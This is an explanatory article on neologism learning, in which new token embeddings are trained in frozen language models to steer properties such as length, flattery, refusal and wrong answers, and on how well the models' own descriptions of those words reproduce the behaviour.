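# Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim on teaching language models new words

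## How a language model is taught a new word

Neologism learning adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it a meaning without changing anything else in the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, John Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim of Google DeepMind used it to teach a small Google model words for properties such as flattery, brevity and factual error. When a request contains one of these words, the answer tends to have that property. The model can also describe the words in ordinary English when asked what they mean, and some of these descriptions produce the same behaviour when they replace the word in a request. A few of the synonyms it gives look unrelated to a human reader but still change its answers in a similar way. The paper was released in October 2025 and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

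Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had put forward the idea earlier, in a February 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and language models divide the world into different concepts. A model's notion of good code or positive sentiment may overlap with a person's without matching it, and each may have concepts that the other lacks. They therefore treat understanding and controlling a model as problems of communication. People often ease such problems among themselves by coining a word, such as "doomscrolling", which saves an explanation each time someone uses it. The three propose coining words for use with machines too, some to convey human concepts to the model and others to name the model's concepts for people.

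### Tokens, embeddings and a frozen model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. In Mistral 7B, an open model on which other researchers have tried the method, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings pass through many layers of computation, and the model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

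Ordinary training adjusts all of the model's parameters, which include the embeddings and the billions of numbers in the layers above them. In a frozen model, these numbers stay fixed. The layers receive a word only as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a position in the text, so a well-chosen list in the right position can act as a word that is new to the model. Neologism learning searches for such a list.

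### The training procedure

The researchers first add one token to the vocabulary and one column to the embedding matrix. They write the token with a tilde, as in ~short, to distinguish it from the English word. They initialize the new column by copying the embedding of an existing word, the starting word. This was "accurate" or "single" in the ICLR experiments and "Ensure" in the position paper. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, and chose "general" because they wanted a neutral start.

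To build the training data, Hewitt and colleagues took questions from LIMA, a public collection of instructions on many subjects, and appended the sentence "Give me a ~concept answer" to each. They paired each prompt with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not. To get the chosen responses, they gave a stronger model the original question and a plain English instruction, such as to be as concise as possible or to flatter the user. The training prompt contains the new word instead of this instruction, so the model can learn the word's meaning only from the difference between the two responses.

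In one such item from Park and colleagues, the question asks whether brain cells can move over long distances and ends with a request for a ~short answer. The chosen response is two sentences long, while the rejected one is as long as an essay. For this word, they asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, for chosen responses of under 50 words and rejected ones of 400 to 450.

In the ICLR experiments, the data for each simple concept was 700 questions with three sampled responses each, or about 2,100 pairs. The researchers kept another 100 questions for testing. They taught the words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model with about four billion parameters that Google had already trained to follow instructions.

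In each training step, the model processes a prompt containing the new word and computes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A loss function turns these probabilities into one number, which is lower when the chosen response is more probable relative to the rejected one. The training program then calculates how a small change to each number in the new word's embedding would affect the loss. It shifts the embedding in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving all other parameters unchanged.

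On Mistral 7B, the method therefore trains only 4,096 values, against 3,407,872 for the version of LoRA that Park and colleagues used for comparison. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, by adding small trainable matrices to its layers. The saving in time is much smaller, because the program still has to trace the embedding's effect through every layer of the network to find out how to change it. For ~short, one pass through the data took about 50 minutes with the new word and 80 with LoRA.

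The model learns to read the new word but not to write it. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues set the new token's score to minus infinity whenever the model generates text, so its probability is zero. They leave teaching a model when to use such words to future work. Park and colleagues do not block the token.

### The loss

Written as a formula, the aim is to find the new embedding $E_w$ that makes the average loss over the data set $D$ as small as possible:

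$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the new word in it, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. The variant bears the name APO-up. It builds on the reward of a response $y$, which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began:

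$$r(y) = \beta\left(\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\right) - \log \sigma\left(r(y_c)\right)$$

In these formulas, $p_\theta$ is the probability under the current model, and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the probability under the reference model, the same model before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ scales the comparison, and both the position paper and Park and colleagues set it to 0.2.

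The first term is the DPO loss, which falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. The second term depends only on the chosen response and falls as that response becomes more probable than it was at the start. Both terms flatten out, so a pair on which the model has already improved a great deal has little further effect on the embedding.

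The position paper's appendix gives the first term without rewards, as the log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected response under the current model plus the same log-ratio under the reference model. The plus sign should be a minus, which makes the term equal to the one above. With a plus, the term would no longer measure a change from the starting point. Park and colleagues give a minus, and it also follows from the definition of DPO in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the APO family of losses. That paper defines the reward as above, and DPO subtracts the reward of the worse response from that of the better one.

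The second term addresses a weakness in DPO. The margin between two responses can grow even while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. This happened in Hewitt and colleagues' early trials, and the text that the model generated became incoherent. Adding the term made training much more stable, and the ICLR paper later found that APO-up also steers better overall than plain likelihood training.

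The loss contains no description of the concept, so the embedding moves towards whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If the chosen responses are also more formal or more cheerful, the word can pick up those traits too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured how much such stray differences matter when training changes a whole model. When the better answer in each pair was a light revision of the worse one, their best run gained 7.65 points on a benchmark of hard questions. When a stronger model wrote the better answer from scratch, training with the same loss lowered the score. Training a single embedding can go wrong in far fewer ways than training a whole model, but a neologism will still be imprecise if the responses in its pairs differ in more than the intended concept.

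### What an unused word leaves alone

A prompt without the new word never uses the new column of the embedding matrix, so the computation is the same as before training. Blocking the new token during generation also keeps it from taking probability away from the old ones. The position paper accordingly states that the output is identical whenever the neologism does not appear. Fine-tuning offers no such guarantee, because it changes parameters used in every answer. The guarantee does not cover prompts that contain the word, where the embedding may alter more than the property its makers intended.

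Neologism learning is mathematically similar to soft prompting, an older technique that also trains input vectors for a frozen model. Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes neologism learning as both a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning and a form of steering. The two techniques differ in how people use the result. Soft prompting puts the learned vectors in front of every input for a given task, and people don't need to read them or use them in a sentence. A neologism is used as a word within a request, so the user decides whether to include it and can in principle negate it, qualify it or combine it with another new word. The basic training shows the model the word in only one fixed sentence, so how far the model follows such combinations has to be tested.

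### First trials: length and diversity

In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on two human concepts, using an earlier and smaller model, Gemma 2B. The first was keeping to a requested length, which models of that generation had trouble doing when that length was far from what they would otherwise have written. The researchers took 700 LIMA instructions and added a demand for either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. They replaced the demand's first word, "Ensure", with the neologism. To make the chosen responses, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, for an answer, counted the words, and told it how many to add or cut until the answer fit. Gemini's first attempt served as the rejected response.

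On the instructions held back for testing, Gemma never met either limit when the request used the ordinary word, but many of its responses did when the request used the neologism. In one published example, the request was for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary wording produced a recipe 344 words too short, while the neologism produced one within the range. Lists of tips and troubleshooting advice supplied part of the added length, and the steps never use the ladyfingers listed in the ingredients. The trial shows that the new word conveyed the length constraint, but it did not measure the quality of the responses.

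The second concept was variety across repeated answers, which matters when someone samples a model many times hoping that one attempt succeeds. To build the pairs, the researchers showed Gemini up to four of its earlier responses to an instruction and asked for a different one. They used the neologism in a phrase to request the model's second response, its third, and so on. In each pair, the chosen response was the one with the requested number, and the rejected response was the one before it.

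They tested this word on a game in which the model must guess the correct whole number from 1 to 9 and may guess repeatedly. Guesses made uniformly at random find the number within 10 tries 69% of the time, and within 40 tries more than 99% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its expected chance of success was only about 20%, close to the two-in-nine chance that the correct number is 5 or 7. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses spread out and its chance of success rose steeply. They call this a toy example, but it shows that a word trained on answers to everyday questions carried over to a task with a quite different form.

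### Learning a word from definitions

People often learn a word from a definition, without seeing examples of the behaviour it names. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tested whether a frozen model can do something similar. They collect passages that define a concept, replace every occurrence of its name with a new token, and train only that token's embedding. They use the ordinary next-token prediction loss from pretraining, with no chosen and rejected responses. An embedding trained on just one passage can end up storing the text word for word. Sastre and Rosá hypothesize that when a single embedding has to help predict many passages at once, the best one is one that captures the concept.

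Hewitt and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their first concept was hallucination, the habit of stating plausible falsehoods. GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs defining the word, using it 102 times. For the test, Llama had to answer 1,000 questions from memory, all taken from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers, and its classifications closely matched human ones on a sample of 100.

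| Instruction to the model | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond being helpful | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate the new token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Generate the new token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Do not generate "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with all definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

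Forbidding the token lowers the rate of hallucination, and asking for it raises the rate. This is the paper's main result, and it indicates that definitions alone can give a new token a usable meaning. The token is little use as a remedy for hallucination, because the model declines to answer more often and loses correct answers about as fast as false ones. The answers it does attempt are no more reliable. The plain English word has much the same effect.

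The token helped more with a less familiar concept, recasting, a language-teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in correct form and carries on with the conversation. When Sastre and Rosá told Llama to use "recasting" on 215 faulty sentences by schoolchildren, it recast 17% of them and openly corrected 78%. With the token in place of the name, it recast 62%, compared with 23% when the prompt did not ask for any correction. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the rate to 94%, but the model then also "recast" 82% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 41% with the token. It also often left out the follow-up question that the prompt called for.

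Hewitt and colleagues tested how much information a single embedding can hold by training two new tokens. They trained one on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, and Llama could then answer questions about the building, summarize its history and make jokes about it. They trained the other on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, an invented building in Montevideo. From this token the model could tell that the tower was a famous landmark in Uruguay, but it made up dates, heights and names that contradicted the article. Llama already knew about the Eiffel Tower, so the first embedding only had to evoke that knowledge, but the second had to hold the facts itself and mostly failed to. A new embedding seems much better at pointing to something the model can already represent than at storing new facts.

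## How well the new words steer the model, alone and together

Hewitt and colleagues judge a new word by how far it moves Gemma from its usual answers towards the answers in the training data. For each concept they compute an average score for Gemma's default answers, for the chosen responses in the training data, and for Gemma's answers to requests that contain the word. The gap closed is the share of the distance from the default score to the training score that the word covers:

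$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{default score}}{\text{training score} - \text{default score}}$$

One of the new words stands for long answers. Gemma's answers averaged 778 words by default, and the training responses averaged 1,512, a gap of 734. With the new word in the request, Gemma's answers averaged 1,046 words, which is 268 more than the default and closes 36% of the gap. A new word with no effect would score 0%, and one that moves answers past the training responses would score above 100%.

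### Seven simple concepts

The researchers tested seven words on the 100 held-out questions. A program counted words and sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10.

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training data | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short text | words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
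| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Use of "like" | share of all words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | rating | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | rating | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | rating | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and every word except the one for long text closed at least 95%. The weaker result for long text may be due more to Gemma than to the embedding, since a detailed English description of the concept closed only 39%.

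These scores measure only the property each word is meant to produce. An answer of 54 words counts as a success for brevity even if it leaves out what the user needed. When Park and colleagues repeated the work on Mistral 7B, they checked for this by having GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for accuracy and relevance. The median rating was 9 out of 10 with and without the new words, although the unsteered model had the highest average rating.

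### Comparison with a plain instruction

For a harder test, Hewitt and colleagues took five concepts at random from *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). The concepts were references to islands, forms of the word "write", payments and salaries, streams, and images. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: containing the concept, fluency and following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. Wu and colleagues kept the scores separate because a judge giving a single rating usually overlooked a missing concept when the answer followed the instruction. They included fluency because a model could otherwise score well by producing incoherent fragments related to the concept.

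Gemma wrote the training data for this test. It wrote the chosen responses from an English prompt that described the concept, and the rejected ones from a prompt that did not mention it. The researchers then replaced the description in the English prompt with the new word. Gemma's overall scores with the word ranged from 1.54 to 1.91, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for the chosen responses and 0 to 0.4 for answers written without the concept.

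On four of the five concepts, the word and the description scored within 0.03 points of each other. The exception was payments, where the word scored 1.54 and the description 1.72. The answers prompted with the word got full marks for mentioning payments but only 1.56 for following the instruction, so the word apparently drew some of them away from the user's question.

The word was learning to imitate answers that the description had produced, so it could hardly have done much better than the description. For the seven simple concepts, the training data came from a stronger model, and Hewitt and colleagues give no score for Gemma under the plain English instruction. Park and colleagues did compare their new words with plain instructions on Mistral, using the instructions that had produced their training data. Their word ~short closed 95.5% of the gap in length, and the instruction closed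 94.8%. Their second word, ~kidmode, which stands for answers that a grade-school child could follow, closed 69.2% of the gap, while the instruction closed 85.7%.

When English can already express a concept, a new word does not clearly steer the model better than a plain instruction, which needs no training data. The hallucination token that Sastre and Rosá trained on definitions did no better than the English word either. The method is more useful when people can show examples of a property but cannot easily describe it.

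Plain prompts are hard for any steering method to beat. In *AxBench*, simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) later presented a method that changes a model's activations to imitate a prompt, and this method scored higher than prompting on two parts of the benchmark. Those tests used Gemma 2 models, so the results are not directly comparable with those for the new words.

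### Other losses, examples in the prompt and LoRA

The choice of loss made a large difference for some concepts. When Hewitt and colleagues trained the seven words with plain likelihood, which only makes the chosen responses more probable, the average gap closed was 70%, compared with 92% with APO-up. The word for using "like" fell from 103% to 30%, flattery from 103% to 65%, and long text from 37% to 4%. For short answers, single sentences and wrong answers, the two losses did about equally well.

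This advantage may depend on the model. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained words with the same "Give me a ~concept answer" request on two Qwen models. APO-up did better than likelihood on the 4-billion-parameter model and worse on the 9-billion-parameter one. But they were testing whether the model could recognize the concept by its new name, and nearly all of these words failed that test under either loss. Their results are therefore weak evidence about which loss steers better.

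A user could also teach a word by putting examples in the prompt, without training. Hewitt and colleagues told each model that it would learn the word "~foo" and showed it ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. They tried this on five of the seven concepts, leaving out long and short text. On average across those five, Gemma closed 46% of the gap with examples in the prompt, compared with 101% with trained embeddings.

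Larger models learned much more from the ten examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%, so the examples conveyed most of the concepts to a model able to use them. Both did poorly on wrong answers, at about 40%. Gemma's embeddings were also trained on far more data than ten examples. The comparison shows that training helps a small model, but leaves open how much more a stronger model would gain from training than from a few good examples.

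Park and colleagues compared their words with LoRA fine-tuning, using the same data, loss and training settings for both. On ~kidmode, LoRA closed 60.3% of the gap, compared with 69.2% for the word. On brevity, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 346 words, longer than the original model's 303, which gives a score of −16.5%. Some answers repeated the same sentences until they reached the length limit, which raised the average. The median answer had 75.5 words, which corresponds to closing 86.9% of the gap, still less than the word closed.

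They did not search for settings that suit LoRA, and they say this limits the comparison. The endless repetition suggests that the fine-tuning had gone wrong, so better settings might well reverse the result. The experiment does show that training a single embedding can match or beat LoRA fine-tuning without tuned settings.

### Rewording, negation and pairs

The basic training uses only one sentence, so the model might treat that whole sentence as a trigger instead of reading the neologism as a word. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by changing the request and by training new versions of five words on more varied sentences.

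The researchers trained the new versions on ten positive wordings, such as "Give me an answer which is ~concept", and six negative ones, such as "Give me a not ~concept answer". For the negative wordings, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They also trained these versions for about ten times as many steps, so the variety of wordings may not explain all of the improvement.

Some versions also added a penalty to the loss whenever the embedding's vector length exceeded 1. Training can make a new embedding much larger than usual, and the researchers worried about how such a word would behave in general use. The table gives the average share of the gap closed.

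| Request | One training sentence | Varied sentences | Varied sentences and size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One word, several wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two words | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

A word trained with one sentence lost about a quarter of its effect when the wording changed, and varied training restored it. Requests that combined two words were harder. After basic training, the pairs closed only about half the gap, and varied training raised this to 76%. The size penalty gave the best overall average, 89%, but removed nearly all of the gain on pairs. Africa and Holmes also tried training without a size penalty, which made little difference to how well their models recognized the concepts.

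For a negated word, the researchers subtract the gap closed from 100%, so a model that answers as usual gets a perfect score. The 76% therefore means that asking for a "not ~concept" answer still moved the model about a quarter of the way towards the concept. Varied training reduced this error to about a tenth. The score doesn't measure whether the model treats "not" as a request for the opposite.

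Park and colleagues published one example that points in that direction. They asked Mistral to explain natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The ~kidmode answer describes a way for computers to work with words "just like a person does". The "not ~kidmode" answer reads like a textbook definition, and the "anti-~kidmode" answer is a longer technical discussion that lists components such as speech recognition and machine translation. The rejected responses in the training data were deliberately technical, which may have helped the model place the word on a scale from simple to technical. Park and colleagues did not measure the effect across many questions.

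### Three words trained together

Hewitt and colleagues next trained three words jointly, choosing concepts that are hard to satisfy together. A ~short answer is shorter than a reference answer, and a ~numerical answer contains more digits than the reference, which is harder in less space. A ~likely answer is one that Gemini rates as more probable than the reference. For the ~likely training data, the threshold was an average gain of 0.03 nats (a logarithmic unit) per byte, which makes each byte of text about 3% more probable.

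To build the data, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit its answers to LIMA questions to make them shorter or more numerical. For ~likely, they sampled many answers and kept those that passed the threshold. They checked every answer for the other two properties. If a short answer was also likely, it also became an example for a request containing both words, so the embeddings could learn from combinations during training. Because ~likely was much harder to learn, they gave the examples for that word alone ten times the weight.

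They compared the result with few-shot prompting, using five training examples of the requested combination in the prompt. They measured how often the answers showed each requested concept and combined these rates with a harmonic mean.

| Requested concepts | Five examples in the prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
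| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Few-shot prompting worked clearly better than the new words for short answers and about as well on three other requests. The words did better on ~likely and on two combinations that include it. Five examples may be too few to show a property as subtle as the one ~likely stands for, whereas its embedding was trained on hundreds of answers. The experiment did not test a longer prompt or an English description of the concept.

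The score for all three concepts is the harmonic mean of their separate success rates, not the share of answers that met all three demands. With the new words, 39% of answers were short, 47% numerical and 67% likely. With few-shot prompting, the rates were 40%, 87% and 24%. The words produced likely answers more often but numerical ones far less often. They score higher because their rates are more even, which raises the harmonic mean. A simple average would be about 0.5 for both methods.

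Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the embedding for ~likely picked up part of its meaning from short answers that were also likely. The detailed results support this, since ~short alone produced likely answers 72% of the time, compared with 67% for ~likely alone. The researchers argue that the model was not merely shortening its answers, because only 4% were short when it was asked for numerical and likely ones. But only 24% of those answers were likely. That is still more than the 10% ~numerical produced without ~likely, so ~likely seems to carry some meaning beyond brevity, though much less than its 67% score would suggest.

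### Combining words trained separately

Joint training would be impractical for a large vocabulary because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Training each word once and combining it with others later would be more convenient. Park and colleagues trained ~short and ~kidmode each on its own single sentence, with no examples that combined them. When they put both words in the same request, the share of the gap closed fell from 95.5% to 84.5% for length and from 69.2% to 23.4% for child-friendliness. The combined answers also had the lowest ratings for accuracy and relevance.

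Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, had more success with words for procedures. Each word consists of 20 trained vectors instead of one. Every training example requires the new skill, and most also require skills the model already has, so the word has to work in combination with other skills from the start.

Their first test used operations on strings of digits. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to sort digits, add 1 to each and perform five other operations, and then froze it. One new word made it shift the digits to the right, turning 472 into 247. Another made it replace odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, turning 472 into 101. When they paired a new word with an operation left out of that word's training, accuracy averaged 72% for shifting and 85% for replacing. When the training examples used the new operation only by itself, accuracy fell to 46%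 and 36%.

They then put the two separately trained words into one prompt. The model applied both operations more accurately than it did after seeing up to 100 examples of each, at every length of digit string they tried. A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. The model had to use both forms in a short text on a given topic. It usually managed both when given both words, but only the form a word had taught when given that word alone. This test had only 50 requests, and the prompts also defined each form and gave an example.

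Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, took a similar approach and also trained a word for "and". They trained a token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French, in capitals or in 10 to 50 words. They trained each token's embedding to make the frozen model assign the same probabilities to an answer as it would under the English instruction. They then froze these tokens and used pairs of behaviours to train one more, which they placed between the two behaviour tokens. An added loss term kept its embedding from resembling those of the behaviour tokens.

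They left four behaviours out of this second stage to test whether the learned "and" would work with them. An answer counted as correct only if it met every demand. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on combinations that were not used to train "and".

| Form of request | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
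| English instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Tokens joined by the learned "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Learned "and" plus English instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The learned "and" was trained only on pairs, yet it also helped with three behaviours. On those longer requests, the order of the tokens affected accuracy more than the order of English instructions did. The tokens' advantage over English instructions also varied between models. On Gemma 3 4B, the tokens met both demands in a new pair 37.4% of the time, slightly less than the 39.9% for instructions. Using both raised this to 49.5%, and the combination also beat instructions alone on every other model compared. For requests like these, trained words seem most useful when added to plain English.

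## Asking the model what the new word means

The model can answer questions in plain English about what a new word means, which nobody can tell from the numbers in the word's embedding. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recounts the first attempt, which looked like a failure. The researchers had trained a word on terse, single-sentence answers and wanted to know whether Gemma treated it as a word or merely as a switch for short answers, so they asked for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave an invented pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six similar terms.

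The etymology was false, and the synonyms disappointed Hewitt and colleagues, who had hoped for "short" or "concise". They then tried one of the synonyms, "lack", in a request. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." Over the test questions, "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to the training data. It also cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not have the new word in its vocabulary, from 37 sentences to 4.

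Hewitt and colleagues call a model's own description of a new word, in ordinary language, a self-verbalization. They test a self-verbalization by plug-in evaluation, which means putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaves the same way. A machine-only synonym is a word that causes similar behaviour in the model, even though people would see no connection between that word and the concept.

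Whether "lack" fits that last definition is debatable. A terse answer lacks explanation, so a reader who knows the result can see a link. An online summary of the conference version of Hewitt and colleagues' paper reports that "lack" cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5, and that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", as if "lack" were a misspelling of it. If GPT-5 read it that way, the effect would come from an ordinary English word for terseness. Even so, few people would have thought of trying "lack", and it matched the new word's clipped tone, which the researchers did not get by asking Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer.

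### Synonyms and a questionnaire

The researchers asked Gemma what the seven words in the main experiments meant in two ways. The simpler way was to request synonyms. They wrote the start of Gemma's reply themselves, as if it had already begun a list, and let the model continue. This kept the reply on the question without suggesting any particular synonym. For the long-text word, Gemma's list began with "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". Each synonym can then replace the new word in "Give me a ~concept answer".

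A single word cannot express much, so the researchers also wrote a twelve-question questionnaire. It consists of four requests in three versions each. Gemma has to:

- list five synonyms;
- describe what ~concept responses are;
- describe the sentiment with which it will respond;
- give an honest and introspective description that would cause the behaviour if someone used it as an instruction.

Each request has three versions. One stands alone, one adds that the user is trying to understand the model's behaviour, and one adds that the user is trying to understand it as a language model. For comparison, the researchers asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the new word. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed both sets of replies into one instruction for the plug-in evaluation.

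Every question also ends with "Give me a ~concept answer", so Gemma's replies can show the property as well as describe it. Gemini can learn about the word from either.

### How well the descriptions steer

The table shows the share of the gap closed by each new word, by the instruction that Gemini wrote from the questionnaire, and by the synonyms.

| Concept | New word | Questionnaire | First synonym | Best synonym |
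|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% (detailed) | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) | 58% (identical) |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) | 86% (statement) |
| Use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) | 33% (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) | 44% (nonfunctional) |
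| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% (small) | 24% (tiny) |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Instructions that another model wrote from Gemma's questionnaire replies worked nearly as well as the new words on average, and on most concepts they came close or did better. This is striking because the training data contained no definitions of the new words.

In the best case, Gemma correctly described ~singlesentence responses as "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence". The instruction for short text, which calls for "exceptionally concise and direct" responses, is also right but too strong. It led to answers of 23 words, compared with 54 for the new word and 90 in the training data.

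Single synonyms were much weaker. Their 25% average depends heavily on "statement", the synonym for the single-sentence concept, and drops to 15% without it. The best-synonym results are better than a user could expect from asking once, because the researchers picked the best synonym after testing up to ten per concept.

### Descriptions that work without being right

The description of ~wrong has the highest score in the table, but it is a poor one. The training data for ~wrong consisted of answers to a request for something "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". Some of Gemma's replies about the word come close to this, such as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Others describe truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. One gives rules for answering every question with a word from a list that includes "banana", "purple" and "bicycle". Gemini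 therefore wrote an instruction to reply often with one random word or a random string of characters, and to avoid complete sentences.

A model that follows this instruction will seldom answer a question correctly, so it scores very high for wrongness. It averaged 9.3 out of 10, against 7.6 for the training data, which is why the description closed 127% of the gap. The rating does not distinguish a plausible falsehood from gibberish. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description can cause a measured behaviour, but a description can do that without correctly stating what the word means.

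The test can also give a low score to a correct description. "Lengthy" and "extensive" are good synonyms for a word that means long text, but they closed only 13% and 11% of the gap, and "detailed" made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. Gemma may describe the new word correctly and still not write much more when someone asks for "a lengthy answer".

Gemma never states in its twelve replies that ~like answers overuse the word "like", although it overuses the word in many of them. It describes such answers as focusing on individual elements and a single, isolated thought. Gemini's instruction repeats this and adds that the model should use informal fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini took the fillers from Gemma's style, not from its description. If so, the part of the instruction that works is Gemini's own observation, and even with it the instruction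 closed only 32% of the gap.

Flattery may have benefited in the same way. Asked directly what ~flattery responses are, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal in one reply, and clever and playful in the other two. But all the replies are full of praise for the user's insight and curiosity. Gemini's instruction begins by telling the model to compliment the user warmly, and it closed 100% of the gap. The questions about sentiment drew out better descriptions, including one of "playful admiration", so imitation alone does not explain the result. Researchers could separate the effect of imitation from that of the descriptions by having Gemini write an instruction from ordinary ~flattery answers, without asking Gemma about the word, but the published comparisons do not include this test.

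Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, that makes a fine-tuned model report what its fine-tuning taught it. Strengthening the learned behaviour inside the model could make the model act it out instead, for example by answering in French rather than reporting that it switches to French. To counter this, they collected 168 pairs of responses, one mentioning a trait in plain English and the other displaying it, and used the difference between the model's activations on the two to keep it describing the behaviour. The neologism questionnaire has no such safeguard, and it ends by asking for a ~concept answer, which encourages the model to act the concept out.

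### Traces of the starting word

The published lists of synonyms suggest that some of the starting word's meaning survives training. The new word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms for it. In one reply, Gemma also described "single" as an interesting word that can apply to an apple, a shoe or a person without a partner. All five synonyms left the use of "like" almost unchanged.

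The word for short text began as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for single sentences also shows a trace of "accurate". In one reply, Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", although the user had written only the new word. The flattery list also contains "unique", "distinct" and "individual", which are closer to "single" than to praise, while "unmatched" and "unrivaled" fit both meanings.

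Asking Gemma for an "accurate" answer closes 27% of the gap for short text without any training. "Corresponding", which has no obvious connection with brevity, closes 31%. These words may be neighbours of the starting word that happen to shorten Gemma's answers, rather than machine-only synonyms that reveal what the embedding has learned.

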